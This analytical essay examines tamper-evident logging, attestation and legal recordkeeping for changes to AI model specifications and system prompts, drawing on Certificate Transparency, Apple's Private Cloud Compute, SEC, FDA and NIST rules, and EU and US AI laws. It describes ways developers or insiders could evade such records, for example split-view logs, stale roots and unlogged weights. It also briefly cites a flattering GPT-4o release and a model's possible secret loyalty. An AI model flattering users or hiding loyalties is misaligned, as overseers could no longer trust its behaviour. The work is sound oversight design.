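DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a false certificate for google.com, which someone posted publicly on 28 August. By then, attackers had used it for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, probably intercepting their traffic to Google.

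DigiNotar's own records couldn't show what else the intruder had done. The company generally kept its logs on the same servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They could draw tentative conclusions from suspicious entries but couldn't conclude anything from their absence. The intruder might have issued certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. The rules therefore required revoking every certificate from the affected authorities, including the good ones. An AI developer would have much the same problem if an intruder took over the only server holding its specification's history.

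### Who writes to the logs and who watches them

Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, was a response to the DigiNotar attack and others like it, according to the project's *Our Story*. Google started the first log in March 2013.

Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, but most come from the certificate authorities. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the second version of the technical standard, explains that the log returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect a promise to include the certificate. If the log doesn't include it, the timestamp is signed evidence of the broken promise.

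Browsers give authorities a strong reason to log their certificates. Chrome rejects a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from two logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. At least two organisations must run those logs. For years an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules, although the browser wouldn't accept it. According to DigiCert (2026), a large authority, Chrome's rules have required authorities to log every certificate since 15 June 2026.

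The logs don't check whether a site's owner asked for a certificate, so owners have to watch for ones they don't recognise or use a service that does. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Google discovered this way that the certificate authority Symantec had wrongly issued a certificate for google.com. In 2016 Facebook used the logs to discover that someone had broken one of its internal policies. The logs also revealed that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates, and WoSign later lost its trusted status.

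This works well because every certificate names a site whose owner knows whether it is legitimate. In a log of specification changes, the closest equivalent to the site owner is the person named as approver. A developer could automatically email approvers whenever an entry names them. Someone who had never seen version 2 would then know at once that the approval was false.

### Four versions in a Merkle tree

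Certificate Transparency relies on Merkle trees. Suppose the invented developer logs four versions of its specification. Version 1 forbids the model from helping to switch off logging. Kessler softens the wording in version 2, Moreau restores the old rule in version 3, and version 4 is a later, routine change. Each entry contains the text, the time and the account. Versions 1 and 3 have the same text but different times, so their hashes differ.

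The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

```
             root4
            /     \
          p         q
         / \       / \
        a   b     c   d
        |   |     |   |
        v1  v2    v3  v4

a = H(0, v1)    b = H(0, v2)    c = H(0, v3)    d = H(0, v4)
p = H(1, a, b)  q = H(1, c, d)
root4 = H(1, p, q)
```

The 0 marks the hash of an entry and the 1 marks the hash of a pair. Without these marks, someone could present the pair *a*, *b* as a log entry.

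Now suppose a journalist has a copy of version 2 and the value of root4, and wants to know whether version 2 is in the log. The developer sends her two hashes, *a* and *q*. She computes *b* from her copy and works upwards:

```
b      = H(0, v2)
p      = H(1, a, b)
result = H(1, p, q)
```

If the result equals root4, version 2 is the second entry in the log. She can confirm this without seeing the other three versions. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log with a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes. In a simple chain like Git's, she would have to work through every later record.

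When the developer adds version 5, the new root combines the old root with the hash of the new entry:

```
e     = H(0, v5)
root5 = H(1, root4, e)
```

The developer sends *e*, and the journalist combines it with the root4 she kept. If the result equals root5, the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. This proof needs only one hash because four entries fill a tree exactly. The step from five entries to six takes three hashes: *e*, root4, and the hash *f* of version 6. She first checks that root4 and *e* give the root5 she already has, then that the same two values together with *f* give root6:

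```
root5 = H(1, root4, e)
root6 = H(1, root4, H(1, e, f))
```

Suppose the developer later wants to hide that the rule was ever weaker, and replaces the text of version 2 with that of version 1. This changes *b*, which changes *p*, which changes the root. The new root doesn't match the root4 that the journalist kept, and the developer can't send her a valid proof connecting root4 to the altered log. That would require finding different data with the same hash, which is impractical with a sound hash function.

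Root4 is usually 32 bytes long, so she could print it in a newspaper. If she kept only the root, she would know that the developer had altered something, but not which version. If she had also kept *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, she could identify version 2 as the altered entry, but she would still need a copy of the text to read the original wording.

### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest developer could avoid all these checks by keeping two logs from the start. It could give customers a log that includes version 2 and give auditors a log that goes straight from version 1 to version 3. Both logs would be valid trees, and every proof that either group asked for would pass.

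Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can do this and that users therefore have to trust each log. It happened by accident at least once, in 2016, when the Spanish certificate authority Izenpe reused its log's signing key for testing and produced two conflicting versions of the log. Izenpe was eventually disqualified from running a log.

The customers and auditors would discover the trick if they compared roots, but they may never do so. Independent organisations called witnesses therefore do it for them. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the process. The log sends the witness its latest root, with a proof that the new tree extends the one the witness last signed. The witness checks the proof and adds its own signature. If an honest witness has signed the customers' root, it will refuse to sign the auditors' root, because no valid proof connects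 them. The witness has to store only the latest root, so witnessing takes very few resources.

The number of signatures matters. If there are *n* witnesses, and customers insist on *k* signatures while auditors insist on *m*, the two groups must have at least this many witnesses in common:

smallest overlap = *k* + *m* − *n*

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda set up a log with three witnesses and required signatures from two. Any two pairs share at least one witness, so a developer could not show customers and auditors different logs unless a shared witness signed both. If customers and auditors each accepted signatures from any three of ten witnesses, they might have no witness in common, and a developer could show them different logs without any witness doing wrong. Valsorda's remedy is to give the people monitoring the log signatures from at least eight of the ten, which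 guarantees that they share at least one witness with every customer. The protection can still depend on a single witness being honest. A developer can require more signatures to increase the overlap, but the log will then stop more often because a witness is offline.

The witnesses also need to be independent of the developer and of each other. Transparency.dev describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians around the world, all backed by the reputation of a single Google team. This would be a poor arrangement for a log of Google's own model specifications.

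A developer might also hide a recent edit by showing auditors last week's root, which is genuine and properly signed. Valsorda's first version had this weakness. He suggests checking the time on the witnesses' signatures, which takes about 15 lines of code.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple uses a public log to help decide which servers an iPhone can trust. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple launched in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. Apple promises that its servers don't retain the requests and that its own staff can't look at them. Users can't see what software a distant server runs, so Apple's system checks it for them in five steps:

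1. Apple prepares a version of the server software, adds its hash to a public log, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes the hash of the software it loads.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a public key belonging to the server.
4. The phone checks the signature and confirms that the hash is in the log.
5. If both checks pass, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. If either fails, the phone doesn't send the request.

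The signed statement in the third step is the attestation, and Converge Digest reports that every server has to present one. Suppose an engineer secretly adds a program that copies users' requests. The software's hash changes, so phones won't send requests to the server. The engineer could get the new hash added to the log, but that would put the altered software on the public record, where researchers could look for it.

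The phone can check only that the server runs the same listed software that everyone else has had a chance to examine. Someone with the necessary skill still has to examine that software to judge whether it is safe.

### The move to Google's data centres

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it was extending the system beyond its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that new AI features will run on Google Cloud, using models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. The servers combine NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google's cloud*.

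Apple announced the extension before it was finished. MacRumors (2026) reports that Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually during beta testing, and that its devices would trust only software Apple had approved. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the Google Cloud version as a preview that would continue through the summer while Apple's own servers kept running.

Apple invites outsiders to look for faults. It has published software and research tools for the original system, and plans to publish the Google Cloud software and let researchers test live servers in a special mode through its bug bounty programme. As of July, it had not yet published the updated security guide. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, write that the new platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency. Because Google helped build the platform, the word of a researcher who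 had tried and failed to break it would be stronger evidence.

Using hardware from several companies also means trusting more parties. An attestation is a signature, so anyone who stole the hardware's signing key could make a server running altered software appear genuine. InfoQ reports that DigiCert is providing independent attestation for Google's secure cloud machines, so that customers don't have to rely on Google alone.

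Google offers a similar service for its own models. MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) describes it as a close parallel to Apple's.

### Attesting a system prompt

Chan proposes applying the same method to system prompts. The developer would put the hash of each approved prompt in a public log. The server's software would hash the prompt it was about to give the model, and the hardware would include that hash in its signed statement. A customer's program would refuse to use the server if the hash wasn't in the log.

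Checking Grok's prompt against a public log would probably have exposed the change made in May 2025. The person who bypassed review would have had to either leave the new prompt out of the log, which would have made the check fail, or add it where the public could see it. But somebody has to make the check. Private Cloud Compute can rely on the user's phone to do it, while people who read Grok's replies on X had no equivalent. A chatbot's website is little better, because the developer supplies the page and could leave the check out. Companies that connect their own programs to a model are in the best position to insist on the check.

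The server would also have to hash the complete instructions after its software had put them together. xAI said that a code update in July 2025 had added old instructions to the ones it published. If the hardware had signed only the hash of the main prompt file, the check would have passed while Grok was praising Hitler.

Even that might not be enough if the old instructions had once been approved. Valsorda points out that a proof of inclusion shows that an entry is in the log, not that it is the latest one, so a server could load last year's prompt and still pass the check. A developer could solve this by giving every approved prompt an expiry date and logging it again when it expires.

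Certificate authorities currently sign a certificate first and log it afterwards. Transparency.dev describes a planned replacement, Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the authority must log a certificate before signing the log's root and collecting the witnesses' signatures. The practical reason for rethinking the current system, according to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), is that quantum-resistant signatures are much larger and would slow connections down. Logging a prompt first would also prevent any server from using it before outsiders can see that it exists.

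Some developers won't want to publish their prompts. They could log only hashes, but a short secret can be guessed from its hash, as with the phone number on Wikipedia. Valsorda had the same problem with email addresses and replaced ordinary hashes with a type that only the holder of a private key can compute, though anyone can check the result. It would be simpler for a developer to add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, and give the prompt and the number to an auditor. The public could then see when the prompt changed without seeing what changed.

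The server's software is harder to keep secret. People can't learn much from its hash unless they can examine the program, which a developer may consider commercially valuable. Chan also expects attestation to slow the service down, although he gives no figure. He suggests that developers announce their plans, since a company may accept these drawbacks more readily if it knows its competitors will do the same.

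### Why a signed prompt says nothing about training

Suppose the invented developer has two models with the same attested prompt. It trained one before Kessler's edit, and the other on examples that a scheduled job scored against the softened rule. Both servers would send the same prompt hash and pass the check. The flattering version of GPT-4o would also have passed, because OpenAI caused the flattery through training.

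Hardware could sign hashes of other things besides the prompt:

| What the hardware signs | What an outsider can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the prompt | The server used a logged prompt | How the model responds to it |
| Hash of the server software | The server runs a program that others can inspect | Whether the inspectors missed something |
| Hash of the weights | These are the weights that someone tested | What else the model learned in training |
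| Hashes of a training job's inputs and the resulting weights | Which specification and data the job used | How they changed the model's behaviour |

Signing the weights would stop a developer from giving testers one model and customers another. It would not reveal whether the model has a secret loyalty, because a hash only identifies the weights.

The last row comes closest to what an auditor of a specification needs. With a signed record of each training job, the auditor could tell whether any job had read version 2. But a large model goes through many jobs, and if even one lacked a record, the auditor couldn't rule out that it had used the softened rule or tampered data.

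### Joining changes to approvals

Attestation can't supply an approval, because an approval is a human decision, but the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose can record approvals alongside technical events. Small programs attached to the training and serving software automatically log events such as the start of a training run or a change to a server's settings. People use a separate command to record their decisions and what each one covers.

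They distinguish an approval from a waiver, which permits someone to depart from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. Here is how Kessler's weekend might look in such a trail, using invented entries and three of their event types:

```
Fri 17:50  RiskWaiver            review lead  softer logging rule,

test system only, to Monday
Fri 18:42  ServingConfigChanged  dkessler     prompt uses version 2
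Fri 18:43  DeploymentCompleted   release job  version 2, all users
```

A revision history would contain only Kessler's edit, and an auditor who found the waiver in somebody's email might conclude that the edit was fine. With all three entries, the auditor can see that the waiver covered a test system but the deployment reached everyone. A program could also catch this mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues suggest rules for risky systems, such as requiring an approval of the right scope before any deployment.

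When several companies share responsibility for a product, a company that won't hand over its full log can give its partners signed references to particular entries, along with hashes and version numbers. Partners can later check that an entry they are shown is the one the company referred to.

The researchers leave it to future studies to examine how developers and auditors would use the trail in practice. They also worry that such logs could be used to monitor employees, and they want access to the logs to be limited and recorded. This concern is reasonable for a specification team, because the logs would permanently record its members' rejected wording and working hours.

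### What it costs to keep the records

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that records each action, who approved it and what it changed. The log combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and regularly publishes a Merkle root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Recording an action typically took about 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes.

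The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, which has no later entry to expose a change. Adding Merkle trees revealed them at all ten. Neither method detected two conflicting versions of the log, which the researchers found only by comparing them with the published roots.

At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing a root after every 100 actions cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A specification changes far less often than an agent acts. A developer who published five new roots a week would spend about 60 cents a year on the cheap blockchain, or $1,800 on the main Ethereum network.

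Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much a system slows down when it waits until the record of each decision is safely on disk before confirming it. When the system confirmed records still held in temporary memory, where a crash would erase them, it handled about 27,000 requests a second. When it waited for the disk, it handled about 240, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding more workers didn't help, because the records had to go into a single sequence and the workers had to queue.

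Nobody would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds when saving a specification, so a developer has no good reason to let a change take effect before its record is safely stored. Delays could matter more when logging every answer from a popular chatbot. Beshane's measurements come from one laptop-class processor and Bindschaedler's mostly from simulated agents, so a large service would need to run its own tests.

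Bindschaedler and colleagues also limit what an auditor sees by encrypting each entry with its own key. A company can hand over the keys to three entries without revealing the other thousand. This protects unrelated drafts as long as the auditor and the company cooperate, but someone who obtained the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, could read everything in it.

### Missing entries and bad approvals

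An engineer who copies a new weights file onto a server without using the normal release program may leave no entry in the log. The Merkle tree will still be valid, and the witnesses will still sign it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system protects the actions it records but doesn't guarantee that every action gets recorded. They also say that new entries can't be trusted after an intruder takes over the machine.

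Certificate Transparency reduces this problem because browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. Private Cloud Compute reduces it because phones won't send data to servers running unlisted software. A developer could similarly set up its servers to reject any weights or prompt without a log entry, and its training jobs to block any specification without a recorded approval. To get around these checks, the engineer would then have to alter the software that enforces them. Attestation could reveal that change if the attested hash covered this software and someone outside the engineer's control checked the hash.

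Bad approvals are a different kind of failure. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people who have checked that a log works properly tend to forget they haven't checked whether its entries are legitimate. If an executive with real authority approves Kessler's softer wording as a favour to a customer, every proof will still pass.

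## What existing law requires of change records

A developer that logs changes to its specification must decide what each entry should contain, how long to keep it and who may read it. US stockbrokers and drug makers have long had to follow legal rules on these points. The rules don't cover model specifications, but they show what regulators demand when they need to detect changes to a record.

### Stockbrokers

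Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the business records that brokers must preserve. Until recently, a broker that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC added an alternative in October 2022, according to its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). A broker may now use an ordinary, editable system if it also keeps a complete time-stamped audit trail.

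The US government's online edition of its regulations gives the current text in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. The trail must include:

- every modification or deletion of a record or any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record;
- the identity of the individual responsible, "if applicable";
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

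SEC staff, state securities regulators and the industry's self-regulatory bodies can inspect the records. Brokers must keep some core records, such as daily lists of trades, for six years and many others for three.

The nearest equivalent to a model specification is a broker's compliance manual, which tells staff how to follow the law. Brokers must keep each manual, with all its updates and revisions, until three years after they stop using it.

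The audit trail doesn't have to cover drafts. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a daily list of trades that grows with every purchase and sale. The broker needs a trail for the finished list but not for the versions that precede it. This is sensible for a list that nobody relies on until it is finished, but it would be a bad rule for a specification, because a training job can read a draft. A developer that borrowed the rule should treat a draft as a final record as soon as a prompt or a training job uses it.

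Brokers must keep their business communications, including internal memos and any approvals of them, for three years. An AI developer with the same duty would have to keep some of the discussion behind a change, such as messages in which colleagues objected to a softer rule.

Another provision covers reports that a broker's computers generate to flag unusual activity in customer accounts. The broker may discard a report if it can reproduce it on request during the next 18 months. If the broker has changed its system so much that it can't reproduce the report, it must be able to state the parameters that produced the original. A similar duty would have helped ChatGPT users in January 2026, when OpenAI accidentally reduced a model's thinking time, because an inspector could have asked for the setting behind a particular answer.

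### Drug makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rule for electronic records, *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR, title 21, section 11.10). Companies must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever someone creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information". The FDA may review and copy the trail, and the company must keep it at least as long as the record it describes, which for a batch of medicine is generally at least a year after the expiry date.

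The rule's paragraph on audit trails doesn't list the person's name as a field. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains that the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) rules require companies to trace each change to a specific individual. Employees therefore can't share a login that lets them alter data, although they may share a read-only one.

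The FDA is much stricter than the SEC about unfinished work. It expects a laboratory to save its data after each step of an analysis, not just at the end of a series, and to record aborted runs. Staff may not write results on loose paper that they throw away after copying the results into the official notebook. One reason is that a dishonest laboratory could otherwise repeat a test until the medicine passed and keep only the last result. A specification team that saved only its releases could hide rejected wording in the same way.

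A drug company's quality unit must also review the production records, including their audit trails, before the company releases a batch. If the invented developer's review group reviewed the specification's revision history before each release, it would find Kessler's edit and Moreau's reversal.

### Whether a wiki history would be enough

A company that kept its specification on MediaWiki would already have much of what both rules require:

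| | Rule 17a-4 | Section 11.10 | MediaWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | All modifications and deletions | All actions that create, modify or delete a record | All saved revisions, with deletions in a separate log |
| Time | Date and time | Date and time, from a computer | Time to the second, from the server |
| Person | The individual, "if applicable" | A specific individual, according to FDA guidance | An account name |
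| Earlier text | The broker must be able to re-create it | Later changes must not obscure it | Stored, but database engineers can alter it |
| Retention | Often three or six years | As long as the underlying record | No set period |

The company could give each employee a personal login and ban shared ones, so that each account name identifies one person. WilmerHale notes that brokers may use unique identifiers for individuals in the audit trail, so a label such as "policy writer 4" could be acceptable if the company kept a record of who it refers to.

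Hidden revisions needn't be a problem either, as long as inspectors can read them, which Wikipedia's old Oversight tool would have prevented.

The database is harder to fix, because engineers can still bypass the page history. The FDA recommends that system administrators not be responsible for the content of the records. Brokers must also have a backup system or an equivalent, and their software must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. A standard wiki needs extra work to do any of this.

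Even a wiki with all these improvements might not show whether anyone had approved Kessler's edit, because neither rule lists approval among an audit trail's contents. The FDA treats an email authorising a batch's release as a record it may inspect, but an investigator would have to match the email to the change.

### Controls that make a record credible

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals directly with approvals. It was written for federal agencies and is widely used elsewhere. Three groups of its controls are most relevant to a model specification.

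Under separation of duties, an organisation identifies tasks that one person shouldn't combine and sets its access rules accordingly. For example, NIST says that staff who manage access to a system shouldn't also manage its audit logs. Otherwise, an administrator could give an accomplice access to the specification and then delete the log entry that recorded the access being granted.

NIST wants an organisation to decide which kinds of change need review, approve or reject each such change, record the decision and keep the record. A stricter option has software block a change until the required approvals arrive. Another option requires two qualified people to approve and carry out the change. Kessler's edit would then have stayed a proposal over the weekend.

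NIST suggests protecting audit logs by storing them on a physically separate system, limiting who can manage them, and requiring two people to approve any deletion. DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority, generally did not store its logs on a separate system.

NIST also describes a check for changes made after approval but before publication, which a release history can't reveal. The system links the reviewer's identity to the exact text, for example with a cryptographic checksum, and verifies the link before release. If the text has changed since approval, the verification fails.

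Two-person approval could slow an urgent repair. NIST advises against requiring it where public safety depends on an immediate response. A developer could let one engineer restore a previously approved prompt in an emergency and have a second person review the decision the next day. The exception should cover only previously approved text, since an engineer could otherwise claim an emergency to add any new instruction.

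These NIST controls leave the organisation to decide who approves changes, how long to keep records and which changes count. A developer could set these terms so loosely that almost any edit would pass, and still say it had adopted the controls.

### When the person giving the order controls the approvers

Suppose the invented developer's head of product wants the softer logging rule as a favour to a customer. She tells Kessler to write it and asks two reviewers who work for her, and whose bonuses she sets, to approve it. Kessler hasn't approved his own edit, two qualified people have signed it, and the signatures are genuine.

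NIST's controls don't solve this. NIST describes separation of duties as reducing the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", but here everyone is cooperating, even if reluctantly. NIST also suggests rotating the approval job among different people to make collusion harder, but that achieves little if they all have the same boss.

An approver from outside her department would help more, particularly one whose pay and job she can't affect. A chief executive's approver would have to answer to the board, and even that may fail if the executive controls the board. NIST allows an organisation to choose such an approver but doesn't require it.

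The protected log is still useful because she can't quietly remove her reviewers' names or the reasons they gave. This works only if the people who run the log don't report to her either. Someone outside the company also needs the right to read it.

The SEC's 2022 amendments weakened rule 17a-4 on this last point. Previously, a broker had to engage an outside party that could download its electronic records and had promised to help regulators obtain them. Now a senior executive can make that promise instead, and the specialists who retrieve the records may report to that executive. This is cheaper and probably works well at an honest firm, but at a dishonest firm the executive under investigation could be in charge of producing the evidence. Regulators can still demand the records, but they have to know the records exist.

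### The EU code of practice

Newer rules written for AI cover changes to some documents, but none of the main ones in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to keep every edit to its model specification along with the editor's name and the approval. The closest is the EU's code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

Developers that sign the code submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.1 requires the report to include the model specification. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the specification must state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The measure also calls for the system prompt.

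The code also requires a developer that updates a Model Report to include a changelog with a version number, the date and an explanation of how and why the report changed. The developer generally has to provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models. If OpenAI softened a rule between two reports, the AI Office could therefore compare the texts and might also receive a reason for the change.

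However, the changelog covers the report, not each edit to the specification. Apart from the regular updates, a developer has to revise the report when it has grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The developer would be the first to judge whether softening a sentence in the specification undermined that case. Kessler's edit, which lasted a weekend, would almost certainly never appear in the changelog.

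The code also lets a developer supply its specification as a link. If the link always leads to the latest version, the text can change while the report stays the same. A link to a dated version, such as those OpenAI publishes, avoids this problem. The AI Office could also save its own copy.

The duties in this chapter of the code apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer may show that it complies with the Act in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

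Chan also points out that developers have to document how well a model follows its specification only where the behaviour relates to a systemic risk, such as harmful manipulation. A model's failure to obey the law isn't on the code's list of specified risks. The rule about switching off logs would probably be covered, because loss of control over a model is on the list, but a rule about flattering users might not be.

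*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* applies to general-purpose models more widely. Its signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date, and they must keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. An auditor of specifications would want a retention rule like this, but the documentation mostly covers matters such as a model's size, design and training data.

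The AI Office can check all this, but the public mostly can't. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls. An inspector who suspected tampering could request the internal edit history, but this wouldn't help if the developer hadn't kept it.

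### California and New York

The best-known US state laws regulate safety frameworks, which are separate from model specifications. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, for example by testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can change either document without changing the other.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

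If this rule applied to specifications, it would answer several of an auditor's questions. Currently, OpenAI must justify a material change to its safety framework, but it does not have to justify demoting its side-effects principle in October 2026 unless the framework also changed. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, but the framework might not have to cover unauthorised changes to the specification.

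The law also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers don't have to state in the report which version of a specification they used in training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. In both versions the duties concern safety protocols or frameworks, so a change to a behaviour specification alone wouldn't trigger them.

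### Federal purchasing and new bills

The US government can influence specifications as a customer. Chan describes an executive order that requires the language models the government buys to be truthful and to be open about ideological judgments. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, lists information that agencies can request from sellers, including steps that affect the accuracy of a model's answers. An agency could reasonably argue that this includes changes to a specification's rules on honesty. The order doesn't cover most other behaviour, including whether a model may switch off its logs.

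An agency could go further in its purchasing contract by requiring the seller to keep the full revision history and let a government auditor read it, much as regulators can read a broker's records. That would protect the government as a customer, but other users would benefit only if the seller applied the same controls to the models it sells them.

Legislators have so far taken more interest in what specifications contain than in records of how they change. McMullan and Frazier mention a bill in Congress modelled on the executive order and another that passed the Iowa House, and they expect more attempts to regulate the values that developers write into these documents. Such a law could govern what a specification contains without requiring the developer to keep the previous version. Many states are considering AI bills, though, and a duty to keep records could be added to one of them.

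### Cost, secrecy and free speech

Keeping every change would cost developers more in staff time than in storage. Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since a specification is a text document and most developers already use software that saves its versions. The SEC introduced its audit-trail option partly so that brokers could rely on the systems they already used for business. To limit staff time, a developer could record every edit automatically and require two approvals only for changes to safety rules and authority levels, as long as software, not the editor, determined the category of each edit. Small companies would still find this harder, and lawmakers could exempt them, as California does by limiting its framework duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

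The worry about trade secrets is stronger. Edits and comments could reveal how a company produces its training data or which product it plans to launch. Chan suggests that developers could give a government client documents with fewer redactions than the public versions. Similarly, under Rule 17a-4, regulators can already see a broker's records but competitors can't. The public then has to trust the regulator to look, which is a real loss, but the public gets even less from a history that only the developer can read.

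Drafts can show attackers a model's weak points, so an agency that held every developer's full revision history would be an attractive target. Brokers avoid this risk by keeping their own records until a regulator asks for them. AI developers could do the same and give an outsider only the hashes, so that they couldn't rewrite the history without detection before an inspection.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a law could require. McMullan and Frazier argue that courts would probably strike down many attempts to dictate a specification's values, because the document expresses its authors' views. They think a law requiring companies to publish their specifications would probably survive, since the government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures. The date of a change, its wording and the name of the approver seem to fit that description. A duty to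 justify each change is more open to legal challenge, because explaining why a model should avoid taking sides on abortion, for instance, could force a company to state an opinion.

A record-keeping law might also encourage developers to write less down. Some don't have a specification, and one that does could move its sensitive rules into an internal policy with another name. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the law to any written instructions that a training job or a deployed model uses, which would cover xAI's prompts as well as OpenAI's Model Spec.
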